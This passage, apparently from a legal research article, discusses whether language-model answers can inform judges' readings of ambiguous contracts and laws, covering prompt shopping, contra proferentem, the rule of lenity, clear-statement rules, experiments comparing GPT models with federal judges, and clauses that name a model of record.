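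These figures are a fair answer to anyone who expects a model to be steadier than a person, but they are much weaker support for replacing a survey with a model, because they put the model roughly level with one randomly chosen respondent. Chief Justice Roberts suggested polling 100 people. If each person in a random sample typically misses the group's average by about 22 points, some too high and some too low, the average of 100 people will typically miss by only about 2. Asking Claude Opus 4.1 the same question 100 times would not reduce its error as much, because most of the error would be the same each time.

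Arbel and Hoffman also argue that measuring a model's uncertainty can be useful, since users then know when to be sceptical. But a lawyer who discards the inconvenient answers can no longer measure that uncertainty accurately.

### Disclosure, a standard prompt and averaging

Newsom's remedy for prompt shopping is disclosure, which works only if it is complete. According to Harvard Law School, he said at the Harvard panel that he would accept a brief written by ChatGPT if the lawyer told him so, since the court would check the citations anyway. A court can't check for discarded prompts in the same way. A rule against prompt shopping would have to cover every query the lawyer ran, including those on a private account, and would be hard to enforce.

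In their checklist for responsible use, Waldon and colleagues go beyond disclosure and recommend choosing open models, recording the settings, trying several models and prompts, verifying specific claims independently and bringing in experts. They also suggest that judges could use a chatbot as a "dialectical" partner, asking it for arguments about the text that everyone has overlooked. Rewording does less harm here because a new wording that produces another argument helps the judge, who still has to decide whether the argument is good.

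Courts could instead agree on one prompt and one model. Pruss and Allen accept that this might make readings more consistent and reduce the influence of individual judges' biases. But they object that the subjective choices would move to the engineers who built the model and whoever wrote the prompt, where nobody in the courtroom would see them. Their example is Engel and McAdams's work on "No vehicles in the park". After trying several prompts, Engel and McAdams settled on one that asked GPT how many people in an existing survey would call each object a vehicle, on a seven-point scale from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". Pruss and Allen say that Engel and McAdams treated the survey as the right answer and engineered the prompt to reproduce it.

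That criticism is only partly fair. Adjusting an instrument against a known result is normal practice, and a prompt that worked for "vehicle" would be useful if it also matched surveys about other words that weren't used to choose it. Without that second test, a good match mainly shows that the researchers tried enough prompts to find one that fit.

Averaging over many wordings is a more promising way to reduce instability, and it works best when the wordings come in opposed pairs. If a model answers "yes" to everything, its answers will indicate that Belinda is covered when the question is positive and that she is not when it is negative, and the average will be an uninformative 50%. This cancels the bias, which is better than reporting the answer to whichever question the judge happened to ask. But a court should not read that 50% as a finding that people are evenly divided, because it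 would then find ambiguity in every policy it tested with such a model.

The average of a model's answers depends on which wordings are included, and no list of possible wordings is complete. A lawyer could search for a favourable set of 20 wordings, just as they could for a single favourable prompt. To prevent this, a court could let each side propose some of the wordings, fix the set before anyone has seen an answer, and publish all the results. This would cost very little because queries are cheap.

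Even a perfectly fair set of wordings would not remove a bias common to all of them. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that American law uses constantly. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less. On 19 questions, the models' answers were significantly higher or lower than people's, though the gap was extreme on only four. On a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in 94% of pairings.

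The models also appeared to favour the government and corporations more than people did. Averaging their answers across different wordings of a question would not remove this bias. In a coverage dispute, it would favour the insurer, even though the insurer is responsible for unclear drafting under *contra proferentem*.

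## Reading doubtful contract terms against the drafter

Even an unbiased model could lead a court to the wrong result, because *contra proferentem* can override the reading that most people favour. The rule comes from Roman law, and most modern legal systems recognise it in some form, according to Kryla-Cudna (2025).

### Three steps

Under the usual form of the rule, a court first decides whether the term is ambiguous. If it is, the court looks at other evidence of what the parties meant, such as their negotiations or the customs of their trade. The court reads the term against the party who wrote it only if that evidence doesn't settle the meaning.

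Suppose a caterer's contract promises "free delivery on weekend orders", and a client orders on Tuesday for a party on Saturday. The phrase could mean orders placed at the weekend or orders to be delivered then. If the caterer had emailed the client that Saturday deliveries were free, the email would probably settle the matter. Without such evidence, the client gets free delivery because the caterer drafted the contract. If the client had drafted it, the caterer would win, even though the phrase would be just as ambiguous.

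Courts don't all follow these steps. Leib and Thel (2015), in *Contra Proferentem and the Role of the Jury in Contract Interpretation*, studied American cases and model jury instructions and found three versions of the rule. Most courts treat it as a last resort. Others weigh who wrote the term alongside the other evidence. In the strictest version, the court rules against the drafter as soon as it finds an ambiguity. A federal court in New Jersey took that approach to the word "sudden" in an insurance policy. It held that it could not consider even conclusive evidence of what the drafter intended.

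### Why the drafter should lose

The usual justification for the rule is that drafters will write more clearly if courts read unclear wording against them. A related justification is that it protects the public from firms that write obscure contracts to trap people. Critics doubt that the rule has much effect on drafting, since insurers have kept some phrases for decades even though courts repeatedly found them ambiguous.

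Michelle Boardman and David Horton, whose work Leib and Thel discuss, explain this by arguing that a firm that uses the same contract with thousands of customers may care more about whether a clause has a settled meaning than about what that meaning is. Once courts have settled on a reading, even an unfavourable one, the firm can plan around it, whereas new wording would bring new uncertainty. In *Flipping the Script*, Horton (2009) defends the strict version of the rule because it gives mass-produced contracts a single meaning. He also points out that some courts have refused to let customers sue as a class over an ambiguous standard contract because each customer might have different evidence of what it meant, though that evidence doesn't matter under the strict version.

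None of these justifications depends on the drafter's reading being the less likely one.

### Insurers and policyholders

The rule is strongest in insurance law. A federal appeals court wrote in 1990 that all fifty states and Washington, D.C. follow it there, and some judges apply it while barely checking whether the term is ambiguous. Colorado courts rarely examine what the parties to an insurance contract intended and usually resolve doubts about coverage in the policyholder's favor, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026).

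Policyholders argue that reading doubtful terms against insurers is fair because insurers control the wording. Law360 (2022) defends this view, noting that insurers are in the business of writing policies and often hire large teams of lawyers to do it. Only the insurer can change an exclusion in a homeowner's policy.

Insurers reply that this describes only some of their customers. Law Journal Newsletters' *Returning Contra Proferentem to Its Roots* (2012) accepts the argument for a homeowner who had no say in the wording, but argues that the rules of interpretation are more even-handed than policyholders suggest. Insurers can also argue that they set premiums for the risks they meant to cover. If courts widen coverage after a loss, other customers may pay for protection they didn't want.

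Leib and Thel find that courts care more about whether the parties negotiated the wording than about how large or sophisticated they are. The investment bank Morgan Stanley could invoke the rule against its insurer because it had not negotiated the policy's terms. A much smaller business that had helped write its policy would have a weaker claim.

The rule also applies outside insurance. *Contract Creep* (2019) describes it as spreading from consumer law into general contract law. Leib and Thel found courts applying it to employment contracts, leases, divorce settlements and a letter from one lawyer to another. But courts often refuse to apply it, or use it only to break a tie, when the parties are businesses whose lawyers bargained over the terms.

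### Clauses that exclude the rule

Some contracts forbid reading an ambiguity against the drafter. Judicature's *Nice Try* cites examples from the SEC's database of company filings. These clauses are less common than one might expect, even in contracts between sophisticated companies.

Enforcing a clause that excludes this rule makes sense between parties who negotiated it, but in a consumer contract a firm could escape the rule by adding a sentence that few customers would read. Leib and Thel expect courts to reject the clause in consumer contracts. They found only one case that discussed the question, *McMullin v. McMullin* (2011), about a divorce settlement. The Kentucky Court of Appeals worried that a drafter could plant an ambiguity on purpose and then rely on the clause. It suggested that the clause could apply only to unintentional ambiguities.

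In a 2013 draft on liability insurance, the American Law Institute took the view that parties cannot contract out of the rule. Tom Baker and Kyle Logue, who led the project, reported that they could not find any terms meant to exclude the rule in American standard-form policies, though they did find some in policies written abroad for very sophisticated commercial buyers.

A model given only the disputed sentence cannot determine whether the contract contains one of these clauses or whether the parties negotiated the wording.

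### What a direct query leaves out

A typical direct query covers only part of the first step. *Speaking of Language* (2026) gives an example, based on *Snell*, in which a contractor named John has insurance for his "landscaping" work. The prompt asks whether John is covered, yes or no, considering "just how 'landscaping' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English". The model can't answer that both readings are reasonable. It has no evidence about the parties' intentions, and the word "just" means it should ignore who drafted the policy. The question suits a study of ordinary meaning, but the answer does not determine whether the insurer has to pay.

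The surveys that researchers use to check models have the same limits. In one of the 138 insurance scenarios that Purushothama and colleagues used, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to accessories "while in or on the car". Respondents said whether they thought it covered his claim, but nobody told them to find for Steve if they were in doubt.

Tests of models on insurance claims often require a definite answer too. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested seven models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, on yes-or-no questions about nine claims under a simplified hospital insurance policy. The researchers also had models translate the policy into Prolog, a logic-based programming language. Such a program may apply its conditions consistently, but someone must first turn each doubtful phrase into a definite condition. That choice could decide a claim before a court has considered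 whether the phrase is ambiguous.

One task in *LegalBench* (2023), the collection mentioned earlier, allows a third answer. The model reads a policy and a claim and decides whether the policy clearly covers the claim, clearly doesn't, or leaves it unclear. The correct answers come from crowd workers, and *Thomson* (2026), a report on training frontier models, explains that pairs on which the workers strongly disagreed count as ambiguous. The task has 138 pairs, and its policies include types that Purushothama and colleagues list, so these are probably the same scenarios.

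This task is much closer to the first step than a yes-or-no question is. If no other evidence resolved the doubt, a court could rule for the policyholder when the answer was "unclear". But overall accuracy would be a poor measure of whether a model was good enough for this. If only a tenth of the pairs were ambiguous, a model that never answered "unclear" could still score 90% while missing every case where the rule mattered.

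Models have probably been trained on many decisions in which courts resolved doubts for policyholders, so a model might also lean the other way, towards "covered", because it has learned the legal rule. A judge who took that answer as evidence of ordinary meaning would unknowingly be applying *contra proferentem*, without checking whether other evidence resolved the doubt.

### When 40 readers out of 100 are enough

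In the earlier illustration, 100 readers split 60 to 40 in the insurer's favour. The policyholder still won under *contra proferentem*, but only on the assumption that the 40 readers' interpretation was reasonable.

The result depends on the minimum percentage of readers who must share a reading for it to count as reasonable. Call this percentage *t*, and assume it is below 50. If fewer than *t* percent answer "covered", the insurer wins because the policyholder's reading is unreasonable. If at least *t* percent do, the policyholder wins, either because the term is ambiguous or because it is clear in their favour. The rule therefore means that the policyholder needs only *t* percent of readers instead of a majority.

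| Readers who answer "covered" | Majority answer | *t* = 10 | *t* = 25 | *t* = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| 17% | Insurer | Policyholder | Insurer | Insurer |
| 40% | Insurer | Policyholder | Policyholder | Insurer |
| 60% | Policyholder | Policyholder | Policyholder | Policyholder |

The second row shows the result for Belinda, the sculptor whose bathtub leaked paint. She loses under a majority vote but would win before a judge who thought one reader in ten was enough.

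Courts haven't agreed on a threshold for ambiguity. Scher cites Justice Kavanaugh's observation that judges differ over how clear a statute must be to count as unambiguous. He also quotes Ward Farnsworth, who studied how people judge ambiguity, warning that strong policy preferences easily bias these judgments. A judge can set a low threshold out of sympathy for policyholders, or a high one out of worry about premiums, without saying so. A poll would at least show how divided readers are, but judges could still disagree about what to conclude from it.

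A small poll may not settle even the first question. Each of the 138 scenarios has about 30 human answers. If 12 of 30 people answer "covered", the estimate is 40%, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 58%, a range that includes two of the thresholds in the table.

The number of readers who favor a reading is useful evidence of whether it is reasonable, but the judge still has to look at the reasons for it. The 40 might have overlooked a definition on another page, which could make their reading unreasonable, and a reading that only five people noticed might be sound.

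### A model's wavering as a sign of ambiguity

Instead of using a survey, a court might try to infer ambiguity from the model's output. Scher's experiment, for example, treated scores in the middle of a model's scale as a finding of ambiguity. A simpler method would be to reword the question several times and call the term ambiguous if the answer changes.

A court that treated any conflict in GPT-4's answers as ambiguity would find ambiguity in almost all of the 138 insurance scenarios. The model gave conflicting answers to at least one of the nine forms of question in 133 of them. If people were seriously divided over half of the scenarios, or 69, the court would be wrong at least 64 times, and each time it could apply *contra proferentem* against an insurer whose policy was clear.

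The court could require more disagreement before finding a term ambiguous. In 125 scenarios, at least seven of GPT-4's nine answers agreed, so requiring three dissenting answers would reduce the number of policies found ambiguous from 133 to 13 without any change to the policies. The model's answers alone don't show which cut-off is better.

Some of the wavering also has nothing to do with the policy, as when a model misreads "not" or reacts to an irrelevant remark.

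A model's steady answers can also mislead. The line that Purushothama and colleagues fitted implies that about 30% of people still answer "covered" when GPT-4 answers "not covered" with full confidence. Under a 25% threshold for ambiguity, the policy would be ambiguous despite the model's confidence.

A more promising approach is to predict disagreement among people. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) pairs a rule with realistic cases and has a diverse group of raters judge whether the rule permits or prohibits each one. The rule's ambiguity score is the raters' disagreement on each case, averaged across the cases. Scores calculated with language models instead of human raters had a substantial positive correlation with the human scores. The researchers tested this in only one domain, so it may not hold for insurance policies.

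Even if it does, a court would need the score for the case in front of it. Suppose a clause is clear in nine cases but divides readers evenly in a tenth. The average score would be only a tenth of the score for the tenth case, so the clause would look clear to a judge deciding that case. A correlation also shows only that models tend to rank texts in a similar order to people. A judge would still have to decide how much disagreement makes a term doubtful.

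### Applying the rule to the Katrina exclusion

In the Katrina litigation, courts first had to decide whether "flood" could reasonably leave out water released by failed levees. The exclusion begins by ruling out losses "regardless of any other cause or event" that contributes to them. Insurers could argue that this makes the engineers' negligence irrelevant. Policyholders could answer that the phrase matters only if there has been a flood, which was the point in dispute.

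Judges had accepted both readings of "flood". The federal trial court and the Louisiana appeals court found the word ambiguous, and Arbel and Hoffman report that an Arkansas appeals court held in 1999 that it did not include man-made causes. These rulings make it harder to dismiss the policyholders' reading as unreasonable, though they don't prove ambiguity. The Fifth Circuit found the exclusion unambiguous, so the rule could not help the policyholders.

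If the court had found an ambiguity, it would have looked for other evidence of what the parties meant. Negotiations probably left little such evidence, because the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for the industry, had drafted the policy. Mark Patterson criticised the Fifth Circuit for failing to address the significance of this. Insurers could point out that homeowners could buy separate federal flood insurance. That would suggest that people knew an ordinary policy left a gap, though it doesn't show that they expected the gap to include a levee failure.

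If this evidence didn't settle the matter, the policyholders would win. Their best argument would be that the industry wrote the exclusion and could have added "whether natural or man-made". The insurers would reply that a plain word doesn't need a list of every possible cause, and that a court shouldn't create a doubt and then resolve it against them. This is a good reply if the word is plain, but it assumes the answer to the first step.

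We can't get that answer from Arbel and Hoffman's chart, and might not get it even from a poll. If 30% of homeowners read "flood" as the policyholders do, a judge with a threshold of 25% would go on to the second step, but one with a threshold of 45% would rule for the insurers immediately.

### What juries hear about the rule

Juries decide many disputes over ambiguous contracts. Leib and Thel found the rule that doubtful terms are read against the drafter in the model jury instructions of at least 17 states, which differ over when jurors may use it.

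| State | When jurors may use the rule |
|---|---|
| Delaware | It comes first, before evidence from outside the contract |
| Mississippi, New York, Virginia | They weigh it along with the evidence of what the parties meant |
| Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey | They use it only if the evidence leaves them unable to decide what the parties meant |
| California | The judge tells them about it only if they are deadlocked |

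According to California's guidance, jurors who hear the rule too early might use it to decide the case before properly considering the evidence. This fear is reasonable, but Leib and Thel studied instructions rather than verdicts, so their work doesn't show how often jurors do this. They also point out that the instructions don't show how often such disputes reach a jury.

A model given the rule at the start of a prompt might take the same shortcut. A court could follow California's approach by first giving the model the contract and the other evidence, with "cannot decide" as a possible answer, and explaining the rule only if the model chose that answer. But asking one model twelve times is not a substitute for a deadlocked jury, which consists of different people who have failed to agree.

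Leaving the rule to juries also weakens Horton's argument for it. One jury's interpretation doesn't bind the next, so two juries can read the same standard clause differently. A chatbot's answer isn't binding either, and it would settle a clause's meaning only if a court adopted it in a ruling that later courts followed.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment in which a model is told to apply *contra proferentem*, or in which a clause stays the same and only its drafter changes. Scher tested only whether a model and a court found the same texts ambiguous. Arbel and Hoffman redrafted contracts to favour the other side, but that changed the terms themselves. Arietti and Smítal (2025), in *Contract Interpretation and Artificial Intelligence*, gave six models a real Czech dispute about withdrawing from a contract and scored the answers on 17 criteria, including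 legal accuracy and agreement with the court. With only one dispute, they could not test whether the answers would change if the other party had written the clause.

A suitable experiment could start with insurance clauses from large surveys, including some whose meaning respondents agreed on and some that divided them. For each clause, the researchers would tell the model that the insurer wrote it, that the policyholder's broker wrote it, or that both sides negotiated it. They would explain the rule in some prompts and omit it from others to see whether the model raises it unprompted. Some prompts would also include an email that resolves the doubt, to test whether the model considers evidence before applying the rule. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as who printed the policy, would show whether any extra detail changes the answer.

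The main measurement would be how much more often the policyholder wins when the insurer is the drafter than when the policyholder's broker is. Without any email to resolve the doubt, three simple ways of answering would produce these differences:

| How the model answers | Difference on divided clauses | Difference on clear clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule correctly | 100 percentage points | 0 |
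| Ignores who drafted the clause | 0 | 0 |
| Always rules against the drafter | 100 percentage points | 100 percentage points |

The test needs both kinds of clause because a model that always ruled against the drafter would appear to understand the rule if it were tested only on divided clauses. Giving judges and mock jurors the same materials would show whether people do better.

Policyholders' lawyers already argue that the rule should prevail over a model's prediction. Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* advises them to be ready to call experts to make this point in court. Insurers can fairly respond that a prediction may still help show that a term is clear, in which case the rule doesn't apply. The experiment would be useful to both sides. A model that ignored the drafter would wrongly reject policyholders' claims under divided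 clauses, while one that always ruled against the drafter would make insurers pay for losses they had clearly excluded.

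## Reading doubtful laws in favour of the person affected

An insurer that writes an unclear exclusion may have to pay the claim. Under the rule of lenity, courts similarly read unclear criminal laws against the legislature that wrote them, and under clear-statement rules they do the same with unclear laws that would take away certain rights.

### A stolen aeroplane and a killing on a river

Lawyers often cite *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) to illustrate the rule of lenity. McBoyle had taken a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. A federal law punished anyone who knowingly moved a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and its definition ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits that wording quite well, but Justice Holmes thought that in everyday speech "vehicle" suggests something that moves on land, and the Supreme Court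 reversed the conviction.

Holmes's reason was that the law should give fair warning "in language that the common world will understand", even though he doubted that thieves study a statute before they steal. That line appears in a sample brief in *BriefMe* (2025), a set of tests of how well language models can help write legal briefs.

The sample brief also quotes Chief Justice Marshall's opinion in *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820), which gives a second reason. Wiltberger was accused of killing a man aboard an American ship on a river in China. Congress had made murder a crime on rivers as well as at sea, but its manslaughter section covered only the "high seas". The gap may well have been an oversight, but Marshall refused to fill it because defining crimes and setting punishments is the legislature's job.

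A model's account of ordinary usage is relevant to fair warning, because Holmes cared about what ordinary people would understand. It is much less relevant to Marshall's reason, which would hold even if every reader could guess what Congress had meant to write.

### How much doubt lenity requires

Judges disagree about how doubtful a law must be before lenity applies. That disagreement mattered in *Muscarello v. United States* (1998). Frank Muscarello drove to a marijuana sale with a handgun locked in the glove compartment of his truck. A federal law added five years to the sentence of anyone who "carries a firearm" during a drug trafficking crime. The Supreme Court had to decide whether that includes a gun in a locked glove compartment or only one that the person has on them.

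Justice Breyer, writing for a majority of five, searched newspaper databases for sentences containing forms of "carry", "vehicle" and "weapon". He estimated from a sample that perhaps more than a third were about carrying guns in cars. He concluded that "carries" covers having a gun in the glove compartment. He did not apply lenity in Muscarello's favour, because the rule requires a "grievous" ambiguity and most laws are ambiguous to some degree. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, wondered what the word had meant in the other two thirds of the sentences. She thought the law was ambiguous at the very least, and would have applied lenity.

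Suppose a judge has tried every other tool, including dictionaries and the law's history, and is 70% sure that "carries" covers a gun in the glove compartment. Without lenity, Muscarello gets the extra five years. If lenity requires only a reasonable doubt, a 30% chance of error is surely enough, and he avoids them. If lenity applies only when the judge can do no better than guess, he gets them. A judge who was only 52% sure might spare him under either version. Courts don't state their confidence in percentages, but for the same provision and evidence, the sentence can depend on which version of lenity the judge applies.

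The disagreement continued in *Wooden v. United States* (2022). Justice Kavanaugh defended the "grievous" test and wrote that lenity should rarely, if ever, decide a case, because the other tools of interpretation nearly always reveal the best reading. Justice Gorsuch replied that a reasonable doubt should be enough to apply lenity.

A better count of usage would not settle this. The third of the examples that Breyer relied on was evidence that people do use "carry" in the government's sense, but the two thirds that Ginsburg pointed to left room for doubt. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), supporters of using models in court say that models can approximate a "majoritarian" reading of a text. But under Gorsuch's version of lenity, as under *contra proferentem*, the minority reading can win, so a definition like the ones Newsom collected in *Deleon* would not be enough to decide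 the case.

### When the most natural reading loses

Clear-statement rules protect the interests of governments as well as individuals. For individuals, the usual reason is the one the British judge Lord Hoffmann gave in the prisoners' rights case *Simms* (1999). He said that legislators who override a basic right must face what they are doing and "accept the political cost", because general words might otherwise remove a right without anyone in the legislature noticing.

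*INS v. St. Cyr* (2001) is a leading American example. Enrico St. Cyr, a lawful permanent resident, pleaded guilty to a drug offence in 1996. The government later tried to deport him, and he challenged this through habeas corpus, the old procedure by which a court decides whether the government may lawfully hold someone. The government relied on a 1996 law under which "no court shall have jurisdiction to review any final order of removal" against people with certain convictions. Another 1996 law even had a section headed "Elimination of Custody Review by Habeas Corpus".

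The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that St. Cyr could still use habeas corpus, even though most readers would probably take "no court" literally. None of the operative provisions named habeas corpus, and immigration law had long treated it as different from "judicial review". Justice Scalia complained in dissent that the majority was demanding "magic words". In 2005, Congress amended the law to name habeas corpus expressly.

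A direct query is less suited to this rule than to lenity. A judge applying lenity asks whether a law is seriously doubtful, and a model's answer to whether both readings are reasonable is at least relevant to that. In St. Cyr's case, a model's estimate that 90 out of 100 readers took the law to bar every kind of challenge could be correct, and he would still win. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the student-loan case, Justice Barrett described lenity as a modest rule for breaking ties, but said that under a clear-statement requirement the better reading of a law won't necessarily prevail.

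The judge could instead ask, for example, whether the law expressly mentions habeas corpus, which a model could probably answer very well. But the judge would already have to know that removing habeas corpus triggers the rule, and would still have to decide whether a mention in a heading is enough.

### A war-crimes appeal for judges and GPT-4o

Whether lenity is just judges' sympathy with defendants matters for language models, because if it is, a model that neither feels nor imitates sympathy would apply it badly. The best-known experiment on sympathy in human and machine judging did not involve lenity, but it helps to separate the two.

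Spamann and Klöhn (2016) first ran the experiment on people. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, they had US federal judges spend 55 minutes on an appeal from an international tribunal. They told the judges that the case was fictitious but very close to one that the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had recently decided. Each judge saw one of four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and a precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it.

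The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's traits.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The packet contained the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute, according to a column by Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved in much the same way in an earlier run of the experiment. According to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT-4o followed precedent in more than 90% of cases and the students in 85%, while sympathy swayed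 the judges 65% of the time. The 65% can't be a count of judges who changed their minds, because each judge saw only one defendant.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to take sympathy into account. Neither approach worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

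They call GPT-4o a "formalist judge", meaning that it applies legal rules strictly. They regard this as a weakness, because human judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They also argue that because GPT-4o decided like a student, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students judge better than professionals do. That argument assumes the professionals were wise to depart from precedent. They may have been, but sympathy for one war-crimes defendant over another could equally be a bias.

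The human comparison also rests on few judges. Spamann and Klöhn count 32 and Posner and Saran count 31, so only about eight saw each version, and a modest effect of precedent could easily have gone unnoticed. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, and a judge may properly give a weak precedent little weight. GPT-4o responded strongly to it, which might mean that the model gave it too much weight.

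### GPT-5 and the law of a car accident

In a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used newer models to repeat a study by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law governed a car accident. The French trade article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes the design. The case was heard in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming's fixed rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a more flexible standard, which Klerman and Spamann took to require the law of the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened (Kansas or Nebraska) and which party was more sympathetic, for a total of eight versions.

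GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so in barely half the cases. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, from the Czech trade press, gives the scores for the other models:

| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
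| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The two scores of 50% could come from models applying one rule consistently rather than guessing. A model that always chose the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, which comes to 50% if the versions are equally common. A model that always gave a criminal law its ordinary meaning could fail in the same way when lenity applied.

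Part of the judges' low score may reflect disagreement about the standard. South Dakota's approach leaves room for discretion, so some answers counted as errors could have been deliberate choices. Judges followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or, this time, on the judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, says that the pattern from the war-crimes study held in later experiments. The models' strictness did carry over to GPT-5, but the judges' sympathy did not reappear. Human judges may be less swayed by sympathy in an ordinary dispute over money than in a war-crimes appeal, or the first result may be partly due to its small sample.

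### Sympathy and lenity

A judge can apply lenity properly without feeling anything for the defendant. Muscarello was a drug dealer with a gun, and his claim to lenity was as good as a likeable defendant's would have been. Being unmoved by sympathy could even help, because a judge who finds doubt only in the cases of appealing defendants is applying the rule unfairly. GPT-4o's dismissal of sympathy as legally irrelevant therefore doesn't show that it would dismiss lenity, which is part of the law.

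Posner's explanation of the results supports the same conclusion. In his lecture he said that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to judges' real motives. That story includes lenity, which opinions name and explain, so a model trained on them has probably seen it many times. But the opinions also contain both sides of the argument about "grievous" ambiguity, and some, such as *Muscarello*, mention lenity only to say that it doesn't apply. A model could follow precedent faithfully and still have to choose between these positions.

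Neither experiment tested that choice. The war-crimes packet supplied a precedent, and the accident study scored decisions against an answer that the researchers had fixed in advance. A judge considering lenity has to decide whether the doubt is serious enough, and there is no agreed answer to score that decision against. Posner said that in a close call he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". When two readings of a criminal law are that close, lenity removes the need for a coin flip, because the judge must adopt the reading that favours the defendant.

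### Nearby tests

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how language models apply lenity or clear-statement rules. *BriefMe* includes the passage on lenity as an example for a task in which models summarise an argument, which they could do without applying the rule. Some *LegalBench* tasks test only whether a model can recognise that a judge has used a particular interpretive tool, such as plain meaning, in a passage from a court opinion.

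*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer. It had five models judge whether responses to prompts complied with general rules, such as one requiring a response to "minimize existential risks for humanity". By default, most of the models read the rules broadly. A broad reading of a criminal prohibition catches more people, which is the opposite of what lenity requires.

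But these were not criminal laws, and reading a goal such as minimising risks broadly punishes nobody. Two of the rules that most models read narrowly look more like prohibitions. One required the responder to avoid toxicity, racism and sexism, and the other required it not to offend non-western cultural traditions. Whether models read a rule broadly or narrowly may therefore depend on the kind of rule, and a researcher would have to test this on real offences, with the penalty stated.

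A researcher could test whether a model applies clear-statement rules by giving it the 1996 and 2005 versions of the immigration law and asking whether each one ends the right to habeas corpus. A model applying the rule from *St. Cyr* should answer no for the 1996 text and yes for the 2005 text, while one that follows the most natural reading would probably answer yes for both. The outcome of the real case may well be in the model's training data, so the researcher would also need invented laws with the same structure.

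## Drafting contracts for a machine reader

Lawyers draft contracts with a future judge in mind, and many judges now use AI. Arbel and Hoffman cite a December 2025 survey in which 61.6% of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. The figure covers every kind of use, so the share who have asked a model what a contract means may be much smaller. But a lawyer who expects a judge to consult a model can prepare by naming the model in the contract or by choosing words that the model reads in the client's favour.

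### Naming the model

Arbel and Hoffman propose choice-of-model clauses, which name the model and the procedure for interpreting the contract. Their sample clause sends disputes about "an omitted or ambiguous term" to a named model "in the first instance", under a protocol the parties specify. The protocol would cover the prompt and the "harness", meaning the software around the model and the tools it can use. A model with web access, for example, might find news reports about the dispute.

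In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner suggests that parties name a "model of record" in advance, so that neither side can look for a more favourable model once they are in dispute. He says the choice of model can matter a great deal. He and Matthew Krzus asked five models whether a client should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the client could fully compensate the other side, varying the details over 158,388 runs. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time, though every model correctly calculated the price at which breaking it would pay. The models were giving business advice, however, and they may differ less about what a term means.

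The clause also has to specify the prompt. If it names only the model, each side can look for a prompt that favors it. When Rizner and Krzus told the models to act as the client's attorney, Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.0 points less often. Arbel and Hoffman found a smaller effect in their yes-or-no tests on 145 agreements. They asked in one session whether the first party should win and in another whether the second should, and the two answers were consistent about 85% of the time.

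### Dictionaries, cotton and model versions

Contracts already specify outside sources for courts to use. Arbel and Hoffman found a 2021 agreement that gives undefined words their meaning in Merriam-Webster's Dictionary. Derivatives contracts rely on definitions published by ISDA, a trade association. In 1893 the Supreme Court held that the rules of the New York Cotton Exchange were part of the contracts for future delivery that traders made there.

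There is also a theoretical case for enforcing such clauses. In *Contract Meta-Interpretation*, Bayern argues that courts should first find out how the parties wanted their contract interpreted, then interpret it that way. He thinks a court needs to look beyond the text to find out what they wanted. On that view, a choice-of-model clause would be good evidence of what two companies wanted, but weaker evidence of what a customer wanted if they never read it.

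Even if courts enforce the clause, new versions of the model create a problem. Arbel and Hoffman think that a clause naming a model without a version should cover its successors, much as a federal court held in 2006 that a contract's reference to industry rules included later revisions. A leading drafting manual takes the opposite view, that a reference means the version in force at signing unless the contract provides otherwise. Parties can avoid this argument by stating which they want, but both options carry a risk. If they freeze the version, the developer may shut it down, as OpenAI did with the model in the *Famiglio* test. If they accept successors, an update could reverse the meaning of an unchanged term. They could avoid both problems by naming a downloadable model and storing a copy, though after 20 years that model would be very old.

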